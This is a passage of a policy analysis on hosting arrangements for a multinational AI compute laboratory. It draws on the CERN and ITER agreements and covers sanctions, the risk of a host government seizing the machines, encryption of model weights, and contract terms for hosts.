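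CERN's former agreement with Russia had a better default, since it renewed every five years unless one side gave six months' notice. CERN's Council could declare its intention to end the agreement only if two-thirds of all its members voted to do so. If the laboratory used the same majority, seven of its ten countries would have to vote to remove the host. The host would vote against, so any three other governments that needed its machines could block its removal. But the host could leave without anyone's permission, and six months would not be long enough to find a building, electricity and chips to replace a third of the laboratory.

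ITER's rules do not let the host leave or the other members remove it. The agreement's text in the Official Journal of the European Union requires the host to supply land, electricity, cooling water and network connections for as long as the agreement lasts. This requirement would protect the laboratory well if the host obeyed it. If the host delayed visas or taxed imported spare parts, the other members could ask for mediation, which should take no more than about 90 days. After that, they could go to arbitration only if the host agreed. ITER's 35-year term also suits a reactor much better than AI chips, which will be out of date within a few years.

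Under graded sanctions, the laboratory could penalise the host for not paying or for interfering with the machines, but not for the tariffs. If the host stopped paying, it would lose its vote and later its computing time. Taking away computing time would be a weak response if the host seized the machines on its territory, because the host would lose its usual 15 million hours but gain about 33 million, while the other nine would have 67 million instead of 85 million.

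The threat of losing access to borrowed models, new tests and skilled colleagues would be a stronger deterrent. The laboratory should also encrypt the weights stored at each site and keep the keys in another country, so that a government that seized the machines would not also get the models. Encryption would not protect a model that was running at the time of the seizure, so the most sensitive models should run only at sites with the strongest legal and physical protection.

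The laboratory should therefore have a hosting contract that is separate from membership. A host could leave the laboratory after a year's notice but would have to keep the machines running for two years, long enough for the others to replace them. It would also put down a deposit to cover renting replacements if it broke the contract. At an illustrative EUR 2 per GPU-hour, replacing 33 million GPU-hours would cost EUR 66 million a year, almost as much as the host's contribution.

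These terms would discourage some countries from offering to host. The other members could make them more attractive by paying part of the electricity bill or accepting a smaller deposit from a country that has given the laboratory's premises strong legal protection. If no government will accept even those terms, the members should put fewer machines in each country.
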